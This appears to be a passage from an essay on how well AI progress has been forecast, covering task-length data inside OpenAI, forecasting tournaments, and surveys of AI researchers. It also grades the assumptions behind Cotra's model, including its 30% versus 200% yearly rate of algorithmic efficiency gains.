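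In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data from the companies' own work to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is the best evidence so far that test results overstate progress on messy work. But the set of tasks could change during that period. If OpenAI's staff gave AI harder tasks as they came to trust it, the measured length would grow more slowly than AI's ability. Todd and Naam can both be right, because forecasters could have underestimated how well AI would do on tests even if those tests overstated what it does at work.

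### Near forecasts and distant ones

We don't yet know whether people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next 20 years well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of views. We therefore can't yet use the short-term results to decide which long-term forecasts to trust, though skill may still carry over to distant questions.

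The survey for 2025 had a similar result. People who expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A plausible reason, given by Epoch AI, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. In that case, one year of accurate forecasts can't settle their disagreement.

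Researchers have moved their forecasts for near and distant milestones in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2019 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, while those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. But 49 people who answered both surveys moved their date for AI that can do every task from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, so the later date could be due to chance, but there is no sign that progress toward near milestones led them to expect the distant one sooner.

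One way to test a distant forecast early is to grade the assumptions behind it. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's older model, which forecast when very powerful AI would arrive. The model was about right on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But it assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the review puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. This error outweighed the two accurate assumptions, and Cotra had said at the time that she was least sure of the assumption about algorithms.

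The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts nine to one, but a no would favor the superforecasters only slightly.
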